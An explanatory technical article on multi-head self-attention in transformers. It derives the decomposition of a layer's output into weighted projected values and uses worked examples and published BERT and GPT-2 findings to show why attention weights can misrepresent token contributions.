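# Attention weights and token contributions in multi-head self-attention

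## What attention weights are and how they are read

A transformer is a type of neural network that turns a sequence, most often a text, into a set of vectors and repeatedly mixes information between them. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and nearly all of today's large language models are transformers. The mixing happens in self-attention layers. For each position in the text, a layer computes a number between 0 and 1, called an attention weight, for every token that the position can draw on. It then multiplies a vector from each token by its weight and adds up the results. Software can save the weights while the model runs and display them in a small coloured grid, and people often take them as a record of which words the model used. How well they serve as such a record depends on the surrounding calculations.

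### Tokens, vectors and the residual stream

Transformers operate on tokens, which can be whole words or smaller word pieces (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). For each token in its vocabulary, the model stores a vector called an embedding, with values learned during training. The length of that vector is the model's width, d, which is 512 in the standard model of Vaswani and colleagues and several thousand in many current language models.

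Self-attention does not itself depend on the order of the tokens, so the model needs that information from elsewhere. The original design adds a positional encoding to each embedding. This encoding is a vector of the same width that depends only on the token's position. Many newer models instead incorporate position when they compute the attention weights.

From here on the model keeps one running vector for each position, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. At any depth it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Attention layers, which move information between positions, alternate with feed-forward layers, which work on each position separately. By the sixth attention layer, the vector at the position of the word "bank"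 therefore already includes whatever the previous five have brought in from other words, so the common term "the vector of the token 'bank'" is shorthand.

The remaining ingredient is layer normalisation, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, proposed as a way to shorten training. It takes a single vector z, subtracts the mean μ of its entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned gain γ and bias β to each entry:

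LN(z) = ((z − μ) / σ) ⊙ γ + β

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The original transformer normalises the residual stream after adding each layer's output to it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) points out that modern models instead normalise before each layer, so the layer works on a normalised copy and normalisation leaves the stream itself unchanged. Some, including Llama 2, also use RMSNorm, a simpler variant that skips subtracting the mean and divides by the root mean square of the entries.

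### One attention head, step by step

An attention layer contains several attention heads, indexed by h, which run the same procedure in parallel with different learned matrices. The layer updates the vector at the query position i using the source tokens at positions j that i can attend to. The row vector x_j is the heads' input at position j. It is the residual stream itself in the original transformer design, and a normalised copy of the stream in models that normalise before attention.

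The head first multiplies the input vectors by three matrices, each with d rows and a smaller number of columns, d_h:

q_i^h = x_i W_Q^h  (query)

k_j^h = x_j W_K^h  (key)

v_j^h = x_j W_V^h  (value)

The query and the keys serve only to find the weights. The head takes the dot product of the query at position i with the key of each source token, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way, and divides by the square root of the head's width:

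s_ij^h = (q_i^h · k_j^h) / √d_h

Vaswani and colleagues give a reason for the division. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_h, so without the division wide heads would produce large scores. They suspected that large scores push the next step, the softmax, into a region where its gradients are close to zero and training stalls.

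The softmax turns the scores into attention weights. It exponentiates each score and divides by the total over all the source tokens m that are open to position i:

α_ij^h = exp(s_ij^h) / Σ_m exp(s_im^h)

Every weight is then positive, and the weights of one head for one query position sum to 1. Finally, the head multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds them up:

z_i^h = Σ_j α_ij^h v_j^h

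In an invented example, the text is "The cat slept", the query position is "slept", and the head has width 4. The query's dot products with the keys of "The", "cat" and "slept" are 0, 4 and 2. Dividing by √4 = 2 gives scores of 0, 2 and 1, and the softmax converts these to weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. Without the division, the weight on "cat" would be 0.87. If the value vectors are (1, 1, 0, 0) for "The", (1, 0, 1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1, 0, 1) for "slept", the head's weighted sum is about (0.76, 0.33, 0.67, 0.24).

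The softmax makes attention weights relative. Adding the same amount to every score leaves all the weights unchanged, so the 0.67 for "cat" reflects only how far its score lies above those of the other two tokens. Adding another token with a high score would lower the weight of "cat" even if nothing about "cat" or "slept" changed. A head also cannot give low weights to all three tokens, because at least one must receive a third or more.

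W_Q and W_K determine how much weight each source token gets. Once the weight is set, what the token supplies depends on W_V and the output matrix that follows, not on W_Q or W_K. Elhage and colleagues treat these as two circuits, query-key and output-value, and describe the choice of which tokens to move information from as "completely separable" from the choice of what to move.

### Several heads and the output matrix

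With a single head, each position gets one set of weights and so one average over the source tokens. Vaswani and colleagues argued that this averaging keeps a layer from picking up different kinds of information from different places at once. They used eight heads of width 64 in each layer, which together require about as much computation as one head of width 512. In their translation tests, a single head scored 0.9 points below the best setting on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, and too many heads also lowered the score.

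Each head's result z_i^h has only d_h entries, whereas the residual stream has d. The output matrix W_O bridges the gap. The layer places the results of its H heads side by side in one long row and multiplies:

output at position i = (z_i^1, …, z_i^H) W_O

The layer then adds this output to the residual stream at position i. The first d_h rows of W_O multiply only the first head's result, the next d_h rows only the second's, and so on. W_O^h denotes the block of rows for head h. With this notation, the output is a sum over heads and tokens, as derived in the next section.

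| Symbol | Meaning | Size |
|---|---|---|
| x_j | input to the attention layer at position j | row of d numbers |
| W_Q^h, W_K^h, W_V^h | query, key and value matrices of head h | d × d_h |
| α_ij^h | attention weight of source token j for query position i in head h | one number, 0 to 1 |
| v_j^h | value vector of source token j in head h | row of d_h numbers |
| z_i^h | weighted sum of value vectors in head h | row of d_h numbers |
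| W_O | output matrix of the layer | H·d_h × d |
| W_O^h | the rows of W_O that belong to head h | d_h × d |

We can drop the superscript h when discussing a single head. Some models also add a constant bias vector after each matrix multiplication. The formulas above omit it, as Ferrando and colleagues do, because recent models such as Llama have no biases in their attention matrices. In Llama 3, several heads share the same keys and values, but the formulas still hold, with W_K^h and W_V^h equal for those heads.

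### Encoders and decoders

The source tokens that position i can attend to depend on the kind of transformer. The original transformer, a translation model, had an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder that produced the translation one token at a time. Most later models keep only the encoder or only the decoder.

BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built at Google, is an encoder, so every position can give weight to every position in the text, including itself. This suits BERT's training, which picks 15 percent of the tokens in each text, hides most of them, and has the model predict the originals from the context on both sides. BERT also places special markers in its input. The marker [CLS] opens every text, and a model that classifies whole texts does so from the final vector at that position. The marker [SEP] separates one stretch of text from another, such as a question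 from the passage that holds the answer. Attention heads treat both markers like any other token, so each marker has key and value vectors and can receive a share of the weight.

GPT, Llama and most other models that generate text are decoders. They predict each token from the tokens before it, so they must not have access to later tokens during training. The attention layers therefore set the score of every later token to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of exactly zero. Position i can attend only to tokens 1 to i. The first position can attend only to itself, so its weight there is always 1, and the first token is the only one that every position can attend to. A decoder does not need a [CLS] marker because it predicts the next token from the vector at the last position.

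### Reading the weights as a heatmap

For one head and one text, the weights form a square table with a row for each query position and a column for each source token. Colouring each cell by its weight turns the table into a heatmap. People often shade the words of the text using a single row, typically the [CLS] row in a BERT classifier or the last row in a decoder. They usually caption the result with something like "the model looked at this word".

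*Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, includes pictures of attention weights in its appendix. One shows the weights for the word "making" in the fifth of the encoder's six layers, where many heads give weight to the distant words that complete the phrase "making … more difficult". Another shows two heads with sharply concentrated weights for the word "its", which Vaswani and colleagues took as a sign that these heads help to work out what a pronoun refers to. They were fairly careful, writing that the heads were "apparently" involved. Their claim was about what a head had learned to do, not why the model had produced a particular translation.

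Later work often puts the same weights to more demanding uses. In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025) built a model that predicts which statutes are relevant to a court case from its description. The model assigns attention weights to whole sentences rather than tokens, and each statute has its own attention heads. To explain why the model predicted a statute, they inspect that statute's weights and pick out the sentences "most responsible" for the prediction. They add that users can discard a predicted statute if its explanation makes no sense.

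Using attention weights to judge which tokens matter has practical advantages. Ngo, Tejedor Hernández and colleagues (2025) trained BERT models to assign diagnosis codes to Norwegian hospital records. In *Domain-Specific Pretraining of NorDeClin-Bidirectional Encoder Representations From Transformers*, they chose attention over LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods that estimate a word's importance from how the output changes when parts of the input change. Attention weights give a value for every token and come from the same run that makes the prediction, whereas LIME and SHAP need many extra runs. Ngo and colleagues also called attention "a direct window into the model's decision-making process". Attention does save computation, but that has no bearing on whether the weights accurately show how the model reaches its decisions.

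Drawing a heatmap also requires choosing which weights to show. The smaller of the two main BERT models has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all. A text of 20 tokens gives 400 weights per head and 57,600 in the whole model, but a heatmap usually shows only 20 of them, or 20 averages. Two people can therefore publish quite different attention heatmaps for the same prediction without either having made a mistake.

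Whichever weights researchers choose, they read them on the assumption that attention weights are a proxy for the importance of input features. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of how transformers fail, calls this assumption "intuitive". It usually goes unstated, but *Adaptive Vision–Language Transformer for Multimodal CNS Tumor Diagnosis*, which applies a transformer to brain scans cut into small patches, explicitly defines the entry a_ij of the attention table as the contribution of patch j to patch i. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, make a weaker claim. They grant that the weights do not directly determine the model's output and hold only that they reflect patterns of influence between tokens. Their position is part of a long dispute over whether attention weights can serve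 as explanations.

For a single head, the assumption is that whenever α_ij^h is larger than α_ik^h, token j has contributed more than token k to what the head adds at position i. Many readers also treat the weights as shares, so that a token with a weight of 0.67 would account for about two thirds of what the head adds. A heatmap can explain a prediction only if the single-head assumption holds and, in addition, the ranking still holds after averaging over heads, the vector at each position still represents the word originally there, and the output of the chosen layer carries through to the model's answer.

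## How the layer's output splits into a sum over heads and tokens

To check whether tokens with larger attention weights contribute more, we need to define a token's contribution. For a single attention layer, we can do this by writing the output at each position as a sum of vectors, one for each pair of a head and a source token, plus a constant. This sum equals the output exactly. Each vector is an attention weight times a second factor, which a heatmap of the weights doesn't show.

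### The derivation

Let o_i be the layer's output at position i, now including the output bias b_O that some models add:

o_i = (z_i^1, …, z_i^H) W_O + b_O

Each head's result multiplies only its own block of rows, W_O^h, so the product splits into one term for each head:

o_i = Σ_h z_i^h W_O^h + b_O

Concatenating the heads and multiplying by one large matrix, W_O, is therefore the same as multiplying each head's output by its own matrix and adding the results. McCormick (2025), in *Patterns and Messages*, a series of blog posts on how to teach attention, argues that the usual formula obscures this by making W_O appear to recombine the heads in some complicated way.

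Each head's result is itself a weighted sum of value vectors, so the next step is to substitute that sum for z_i^h:

o_i = Σ_h (Σ_j α_ij^h v_j^h) W_O^h + b_O

Matrix multiplication is linear. Multiplying a weighted sum of vectors by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each vector first and then taking the weighted sum. The block W_O^h can therefore move inside the sum over tokens:

o_i = Σ_h Σ_j α_ij^h v_j^h W_O^h + b_O

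The last step writes out the value vector, including the value bias b_V^h that some models add to it:

o_i = Σ_h Σ_j α_ij^h f^h(x_j) + b_O

f^h(x) = (x W_V^h + b_V^h) W_O^h

The vector f^h(x_j) is the projected value of token j in head h. It has d entries, as does the layer's output. Multiplying it by the attention weight α_ij^h gives the contribution vector α_ij^h f^h(x_j), which token j adds to the output through head h.

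*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) uses this form of the output to study BERT and a translation model, and argues that research based on the weights alone ignored f(x). *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) derives the same sum for decoders, where j runs only from 1 to i, and leaves out the biases.

### A worked example

An invented layer of width 2, with two heads of width 1, is small enough to calculate by hand. The query position can attend to three tokens, A, B and C, whose input vectors are x_A = (1, 1), x_B = (2, 0) and x_C = (1, −1). The layer has no biases. The heads have these matrices and weights:

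- Head 1: W_V^1 is a column with entries 1 and −0.9, and W_O^1 is the row (1, 0). The weights of A, B and C are 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05.
- Head 2: W_V^2 is a column with entries 0 and 1, and W_O^2 is the row (0, 1). The weights of A, B and C are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5.

Because the heads have width 1, each value vector is a single number. For A in head 1 it is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−0.9) = 0.1. Multiplying by the row (1, 0) gives the projected value (0.1, 0), and multiplying by the weight 0.8 gives the contribution vector (0.08, 0). The other five follow in the same way:

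| Head | Token | Value | Projected value | Weight | Contribution vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.1 | (0.1, 0) | 0.8 | (0.08, 0) |
| 1 | B | 2 | (2, 0) | 0.15 | (0.30, 0) |
| 1 | C | 1.9 | (1.9, 0) | 0.05 | (0.095, 0) |
| 2 | A | 1 | (0, 1) | 0.3 | (0, 0.3) |
| 2 | B | 0 | (0, 0) | 0.2 | (0, 0) |
| 2 | C | −1 | (0, −1) | 0.5 | (0, −0.5) |

The six contribution vectors add up to (0.475, −0.2). The usual calculation gives the same answer. Head 1's weighted sum of values is 0.08 + 0.30 + 0.095 = 0.475, and head 2's is 0.3 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.2. Concatenating these gives the row (0.475, −0.2). The full W_O stacks (1, 0) on top of (0, 1), which makes it the identity matrix, so it leaves that row unchanged.

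### Three ways to group the terms

The order of addition makes no difference, so the same vectors can go into different subtotals. In this table each cell holds one contribution vector, the last column adds across heads, and the bottom row adds across tokens:

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Token total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.08, 0) | (0, 0.3) | (0.08, 0.3) |
| B | (0.30, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.30, 0) |
| C | (0.095, 0) | (0, −0.5) | (0.095, −0.5) |
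| Head total | (0.475, 0) | (0, −0.2) | (0.475, −0.2) |

The finest split has one cell for each combination of head and token. For a 20-token text, one layer of the smaller BERT model, with its 12 heads, has 12 × 20 = 240 cells at each query position.

The token totals reduce these to 20 vectors, Σ_h α_ij^h f^h(x_j), one for each source token. Kobayashi and colleagues used token totals to work out which German word a translation model had matched with each English word, since they wanted one answer per layer. The head totals, Σ_j α_ij^h f^h(x_j), leave 12 vectors and are useful for studying what a particular head does. Either kind of total can hide opposing terms. For example, two heads might add nearly opposite vectors from the same token, which would nearly cancel in its token total.

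Many heatmaps average the weights over the heads of a layer, but this average does not match any of the three groupings. In the example, the average weights are 0.55 for A, 0.175 for B and 0.275 for C. But head 1 multiplies its weight for A by (0.1, 0) and head 2 multiplies its weight for A by (0, 1), so there is no single vector for A that 0.55 could multiply. The softmax also normalises each head separately, so a weight of 0.5 in two heads can go with outputs of very different sizes.

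### Why the sum is exact only for fixed weights

The derivation uses no approximations, so the contribution vectors add up to the layer's output, apart from rounding error. This holds for the attention weights that the layer computed on a particular text. Those weights depend nonlinearly on the inputs through the softmax, so the sum does not predict the layer's output for another text.

A token's contribution vector is a part of the output that the layer produced, not the change that would follow if the token were absent. In the example, subtracting A's contribution vector from head 1's total leaves 0.395 in the first entry. If A were deleted from the text instead, and B and C kept the same scores and input vectors, the softmax would divide A's weight between them. B's weight would rise from 0.15 to 0.75 and C's from 0.05 to 0.25, and the first entry would become 1.975.

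In a thought experiment, Elhage and colleagues run a model once, save its attention weights, then run it again using the saved weights instead of computing new ones. In the second run, every attention layer is a linear function of its inputs, up to the constant biases. They studied small models made only of attention layers and ignored layer normalisation. Under these conditions, the final scores for the next token are also a linear function of the input tokens.

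### Where the biases go

An attention layer can have query, key, value and output biases. GPT-2 adds the first three within every head (*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, 2026).

The query and key biases can affect only the attention weights, and in GPT-2 the key bias has no effect. It adds the same amount, q_i^h · b_K^h, to every score in a row, which does not change the softmax. The query bias adds b_Q^h · k_j^h, which differs between source tokens and therefore changes the weights. The key bias can also affect the weights in models that rotate the keys according to position after adding it, because the added amount then varies with position.

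The layer adds the same output bias vector, b_O, at every position of every text. Kobayashi and colleagues leave it out of their analysis because it does not change how tokens affect one another.

The value bias is less straightforward. Kobayashi and colleagues keep it inside f(x), so each token's contribution vector includes a share of it. But the weights of a head sum to 1, so these shares always add up to the same vector:

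Σ_j α_ij^h b_V^h W_O^h = b_V^h W_O^h

The value bias therefore adds a constant to the layer's output, as b_O does, so combining it with b_O instead of including it in f(x) is equally correct. This choice changes the tokens' contributions but not the output. Suppose head 1 in the example had a value bias of 0.5. Including it in f(x) would raise the first entries of the head's contribution vectors from 0.08 to 0.48 for A, from 0.30 to 0.375 for B, and from 0.095 to 0.12 for C, making A the largest contributor instead of B. The bias's share of each contribution vector is the attention weight times a constant vector, so a large value bias inside f(x) can make the contributions look more like the weights.

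This choice does not arise in Llama and other models with no attention biases. However, in a model that applies full layer normalisation before attention, x_j can include a similar constant, the learned bias β, which passes through W_V^h and W_O^h with the rest of x_j.

### Query-key and output-value circuits

Leaving out the biases and any position-dependent rotation, and substituting the definitions of the query and key into the score, gives

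s_ij^h = x_i W_Q^h (W_K^h)ᵀ x_jᵀ / √d_h

W_Q^h and W_K^h affect the layer only through the product W_Q^h (W_K^h)ᵀ, a d × d matrix, where ᵀ denotes the transpose. W_V^h and W_O^h likewise affect it only through W_V^h W_O^h. These two products are the basis of the query-key and output-value circuits that Elhage and colleagues distinguish. They treat vectors as columns, so they write the second product as W_O W_V.

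The layer's output depends on W_V^h and W_O^h only through their product, so the length of a value vector has no fixed meaning. Doubling W_V^h and halving W_O^h would double the head's value vectors without changing the projected values or the output. This is a reason to calculate contributions from projected values.

Software normally adds up the short value vectors and then applies W_O, instead of calculating the projected values, because this takes less computation. In the original transformer, with width 512 and heads of width 64, W_V^h and W_O^h together contain 65,536 numbers, while their product contains 262,144. Elhage and colleagues call running a model with the merged matrices "horribly inefficient". Anyone who wants the contribution vectors therefore has to calculate them separately, using the saved weights and inputs.

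Because the two circuits are separate, the query position can change only how much weight a source token gets, not the token's projected value. Every position that attends to token j through head h receives the same vector f^h(x_j), multiplied by that position's attention weight for j.

Elhage and colleagues found errors in one-layer models that arise because the vector a head takes from a token, before weighting, is the same at every later position. Suppose a head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". At both "in" and "at", the head attends to "keep" and takes from it a vector that favours both "mind" and "bay". The head therefore also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

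Researchers can study the output-value circuit without running any text through the model, since it consists only of learned matrices. Elhage and colleagues did this for a one-layer model with 12 heads, combining each head's circuit with the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. They concluded that 10 of the heads largely copy, meaning that when such a head gives weight to a token, that token becomes more likely to come next. Their evidence was the eigenvalues of the combined matrices, which they consider strong evidence of copying but not proof. An attention heatmap shows only which tokens a head draws on, so it could not have revealed the copying.

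In models with several layers, the two circuits are separate only within a head. The inputs x_i and x_j contain the outputs of earlier heads, so the information one head moves can change the attention weights in a later head.

### Changes to attention in newer models

Many newer models alter the attention layer that Vaswani and colleagues described. The output is usually still a sum over heads and tokens, but its terms change, and the saved attention weights may no longer be the full coefficients.

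**Grouped-query attention.** Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, divide the query heads into groups and give each group a single key head and a single value head. This reduces the amount of data that a model must load from memory for each new token. In their tests on T5 XXL, a text model from Google, eight groups cut the time per sample from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, while the average score fell only from 47.2 to 47.1. According to *HydraHead* (2026), most modern large language models use this design. If g(h) is the group of head h, the projected value without biases becomes

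f^h(x) = x W_V^g(h) W_O^h

Two heads in the same group share the same value vector for each token but have different attention weights and output blocks. *TransMLA* (2025) therefore still writes the output as a sum over all the query heads, and the number of contribution vectors does not change.

An output gate multiplies a head's result by numbers between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the input at the query position. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared more than 30 variants in models with up to 15 billion parameters and got the best results from a gate just before W_O. They start from the same identity, that W_V^h and W_O^h merge into a single linear map, and reason that a gate between them adds a non-linear step.

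If the gate is one number g_i^h for the whole head, the contribution vector becomes g_i^h α_ij^h f^h(x_j), and the coefficients sum to g_i^h instead of 1. In the 15-billion-parameter model, gates of this kind averaged 0.172, and at that value an attention weight of 0.5 gives a coefficient of 0.086. The gate acts after the softmax, as *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out for a similar design, so a heatmap of the weights does not show its effect.

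Qiu and colleagues got slightly better results with a separate gate for each entry of the head's result. The contribution vector is then

α_ij^h (g_i^h ⊙ v_j^h) W_O^h

The vector token j supplies now also depends on the query position, so the query-key and output-value circuits are no longer fully separate. The sum is still exact if we hold both the attention weights and the gates fixed. Qiu and colleagues also tried gating the value vectors. These gates depend only on the source token, so they change f^h but not the form of the sum.

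**Normalisation after attention.** Qiu and colleagues tested normalisation at two points after attention. In one version, RMSNorm rescales each head's result before W_O. In the other, known as sandwich normalisation, the model normalises the layer's whole output before adding it to the residual stream. RMSNorm on the whole output divides every contribution vector by the root mean square of the output's entries, then applies the learned gains. In the worked example the root mean square is 0.364, so before the gains each vector becomes about 2.7 times as long and the vectors' relative lengths stay the same. With RMSNorm on each head, the divisor differs from head to head, which changes the relative sizes of the heads' contributions. In both versions the divisor depends on all the contributions being normalised together, so changing one token's contribution rescales the others too.

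**Learned sink terms.** Some models add an extra term to the denominator of the softmax, so that a head can give less weight to all the tokens at once. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) describes a form with a separate number b_h for each head:

α_ij^h = exp(s_ij^h) / (exp(b_h) + Σ_m exp(s_im^h))

The weights then sum to less than 1. If the extra term made up half of the total in head 1 of the example, the weights would fall to 0.4, 0.075 and 0.025, and all three contribution vectors would halve. The formula for the sum stays the same, but the value bias now adds an amount that varies with the sum of the weights instead of a constant. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have a learned term of this kind in every head, with no value vector attached, according to *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025).

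*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a version of GPT-2 in which each head has an extra learned key and value. Each head's output therefore includes a vector that does not come from any token in the text. After training, most of the attention weight went to the extra keys, so a heatmap of only the real tokens would omit most of the weight.

**Compressed keys and values.** *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a language model in which some layers merge the keys and values of several tokens into one entry before computing attention. In those layers, each attention weight and contribution vector belongs to a merged entry. Dividing either among the individual tokens would also require the weights the model used to merge them.

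## Why a token with a large weight can contribute little

In head 1 of the worked example, token A gets 80 percent of the attention weight but supplies only 17 percent of the head's output, 0.08 out of 0.475. Token B supplies 63 percent with 15 percent of the weight, because its projected value has a length of 2 and A's has a length of 0.1. Even if A had all of the weight, it would add 0.1, a third of what B adds now.

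The length of a contribution vector is the attention weight times the length of the projected value:

‖α_ij^h f^h(x_j)‖ = α_ij^h ‖f^h(x_j)‖

A's weight is 5.3 times B's, but B's projected value is 20 times as long as A's, so B contributes more. Comparing lengths is enough in head 1 because every contribution vector there points the same way, but in wider heads the directions also matter.

### What makes a projected value short

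A projected value can be short even when the input vector is not. In the example, x_A = (1, 1) and x_C = (1, −1) are equally long, but head 1 projects x_A to a value of 0.1 and x_C to a value of 1.9. The head has width 1, so its value depends only on the input's component along one direction, (1, −0.9). x_C lies about 3 degrees from this direction, while x_A lies about 87 degrees from it, nearly a right angle, and so has almost no component along it.

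The same limit applies to real heads, which are wider. The d × d matrix W_V^h W_O^h has rank at most d_h, because its output is computed from a value vector with only d_h entries. In BERT-base, d is 768 and d_h is 64, so a head's projected value depends on at most 64 independent directions of the input. Changes to the input at right angles to all of them do not affect it. A vector pointing in a random direction has on average one twelfth of its squared length in those 64 directions, so the part that affects the projected value is about 29 percent as long as the whole vector. Vectors in a trained model are not random, and training can put a token's vector almost entirely inside or outside the directions that affect a given head's projected value.

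Head h computes its attention weights using W_Q^h and W_K^h, but projects each token's vector using W_V^h W_O^h. A token's vector can therefore have a large component along a direction that raises its score and almost none along the directions that W_V^h W_O^h passes on. Such a token gets a large weight but contributes little, because its projected value is short.

A head also stretches some of its directions more than others. The singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a matrix into simple parts, shows this. Without the value bias, it gives

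f^h(x) = Σ_r c_r (x · u_r) w_r

where r runs from 1 to d_h. The u_r are input directions of length 1, all at right angles to one another, and the w_r are output directions with the same properties. The numbers c_r, called singular values, are the stretching factors. Since the w_r are at right angles, the squared length is

‖f^h(x)‖² = Σ_r c_r² (x · u_r)²

If an input lies mainly along directions with small c_r, the head maps it to a short vector but does not discard it completely. Head 1 has only one term in this sum, with c_1 = 1.35. The dot product x · u_1 is 0.07 for A and 1.41 for C.

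In BERT, which has value biases, a projected value can also be short because x W_V^h nearly cancels the bias b_V^h.

### How much the lengths vary in BERT

Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of f(x) for every token in each of the 144 heads of a pre-trained BERT-base. They used 992 sequences from Wikipedia, with an average of 122 tokens per sequence. Each sequence consisted of [CLS], a paragraph, [SEP], a second paragraph and another [SEP]. For each head, they then calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their mean.

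The coefficient of variation averaged 0.22, so a projected value was typically between 0.78 and 1.22 times as long as the head's mean. The spread was largest in head 4 of layer 2, where lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. It was smallest in head 7 of the same layer, at 0.12, but even there the longest value was more than four times as long as the shortest.

The lengths of the input vectors varied less than ‖f(x)‖, with an average coefficient of variation of 0.12. BERT normalises the vectors at the end of each layer, which probably helps to keep their lengths similar. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore looked for the source of the variation in the heads' matrices. They picked heads at random from each layer and found that the largest singular value was always at least 1.8 times the smallest. (This must mean the smallest nonzero value, since a head of width 64 has zeros for most of its 768 singular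 values.) They concluded that the variation in ‖f(x)‖ comes mainly from the scaling by f. Their figures show that f can produce this much variation, but don't separate the effect of unequal stretching from that of inputs lying entirely outside the directions with nonzero singular values.

A coefficient of variation of 0.22 is fairly modest. Projected values with lengths 0.78 and 1.22 times the mean differ in length by a factor of about 1.6, so variation of this size can reverse the order of two tokens' contributions only when their weights differ by less than that factor. If one token has ten times the weight of another, its contribution will usually be longer. Attention weights are a much less reliable guide to the contributions of tokens whose projected values are unusually short or long.

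### Small weights on long values

A token with a small weight can also contribute more than one with a large weight. In head 1, token C has a weight of 0.05, one sixteenth of A's, so a heatmap of the weights would show C as nearly blank. But C adds 0.095 to the output, while A adds 0.08.

Bricken and Pehlevan (2021), in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, found that many tokens with very small weights in GPT-2, a decoder, had long value vectors that dominated the weighted sum. They sampled 500,000 examples from each of two versions of the model, with 117 million and 774 million parameters. They give the example of a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 20, which produces a vector of length 2, twice as long as the one produced by a weight of 1 on a value vector of length 1.

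Bricken and Pehlevan measured the lengths of value vectors before applying the output matrix W_O^h, and pooled them across all heads and layers. These lengths are harder to interpret than the lengths of projected values, because W_O^h can shrink a long value vector or stretch a short one. Pooling adds to the problem, since a length of 20 may mean something different in each head.

They recommend scaling all value vectors to length 1 in any model whose attention weights people intend to interpret. They trained one GPT-2 model with the scaling and one without, and found almost no difference in training performance, which suggests that a model can do without differences in the length of its value vectors, at least on the one text benchmark they tried. The scaling would not make the weights equal to the contributions, though, because W_O^h still stretches some directions more than others, so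 value vectors of length 1 can turn into projected values of different lengths.

### Attention to [SEP] and the no-operation hypothesis

BERT's separator token, [SEP], is the best-known case of large weights with little effect. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark and colleagues (2019) collected the attention weights of BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia segments of up to 128 tokens. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the weight went to [SEP]. Each segment contains two [SEP] tokens, which would together get about 1/64 of the weight if it were spread evenly. Heads in the early layers put more weight on [CLS] instead, and heads in the last layers put more on periods and commas.

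Clark and colleagues doubted that [SEP] receives large weights because it collects information about the whole segment for other positions to use. To collect that information, the [SEP] positions would have to spread their own weight widely over the segment, but they put more than 90 percent of it on themselves and each other.

Based on the behaviour of individual heads, Clark and colleagues suggested another explanation, that attention to [SEP] is a "no-op", a computing term for an instruction that does nothing. In head 10 of layer 8, direct objects give most of their weight to their verbs. The word with the most weight is the right verb 86.8 percent of the time, compared with 40.0 percent for the word two places to the left. Words that are not nouns have no such verb, and in this head they mostly attend to [SEP]. The softmax forces a head to distribute all of its weight even when its function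 doesn't apply, and [SEP] is a convenient place to put it because it is in every input and BERT's training never hides it.

"What Does BERT Look At?" calculates how strongly BERT's loss on predicting hidden words responds to a small change in each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, the weight on [SEP] becomes large, but small changes to it have very little effect on the loss.

The sum over heads and tokens shows what such a result can mean. Let L be the loss and g_i its gradient with respect to the layer's output at position i. If we treat the attention weights as free to change independently, then

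∂L/∂α_ij^h = g_i · f^h(x_j)

The attention weight does not appear on the right-hand side. The gradient g_i is the same for every source token, so differences between source tokens at one position must come from the length or direction of their projected values. The gradients for [SEP] could be small because its f(x) is short or because its f(x) is at right angles to g_i, but Clark and colleagues did not measure f(x).

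Kobayashi and colleagues did, on data from Clark and colleagues. They added up the weights for each type of token and then did the same with the lengths of the contribution vectors. By weight, [CLS], [SEP] and punctuation stood out, as before. By length, their contributions were generally small. The projected values of these tokens also tended to be shorter where the weights were larger, as these rank correlations between α and ‖f(x)‖ show:

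| Source token | Pairs of weight and length, in millions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| [SEP] | 34.9 | −0.69 |
| [CLS] | 17.4 | −0.34 |
| Period or comma | 182.8 | −0.25 |
| Any other token | 1,944.9 | −0.06 |

An appendix to the same paper describes these figures as correlations between a token's average weight and the average length of its contribution vector, α‖f(x)‖, but this seems to be a mistake. It would be a stronger claim than the one in the main text, because the [SEP] tokens with the largest weights would then tend to contribute the least in total. The number of pairs supports the main text's description. For [CLS] there are 17,443,296 pairs, or about 992 × 144 × 122, which is one for each text, head and query position. Averaging over query positions would have left only 992 × 144 = 142,848.

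A token's projected value in a given head is the same for every query position, so the 34.9 million pairs for [SEP] come from only about 286,000 projected values. The correlation therefore reflects differences between heads, layers and texts, not between query positions. The paper's head-by-head heatmaps show the pattern more directly. In most heads, [SEP] has either a large average weight and a short projected value or a small weight and a long one.

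These measurements fit the no-operation hypothesis well. When a head puts nearly all of its weight on [SEP], its output is close to f(x) for [SEP]. If that vector is short, the head adds almost nothing at the attending position. Where we count the value bias doesn't matter here, because the head's total output is the same either way.

The weight on [SEP] still affects the output indirectly, because it leaves less weight for the other tokens. Suppose a fourth token with a projected value of zero joins head 1 of the example and receives 90 percent of the weight. The new token contributes nothing directly, but it reduces the weights of A, B and C to 0.08, 0.015 and 0.005, so the head's output falls from 0.475 to 0.0475.

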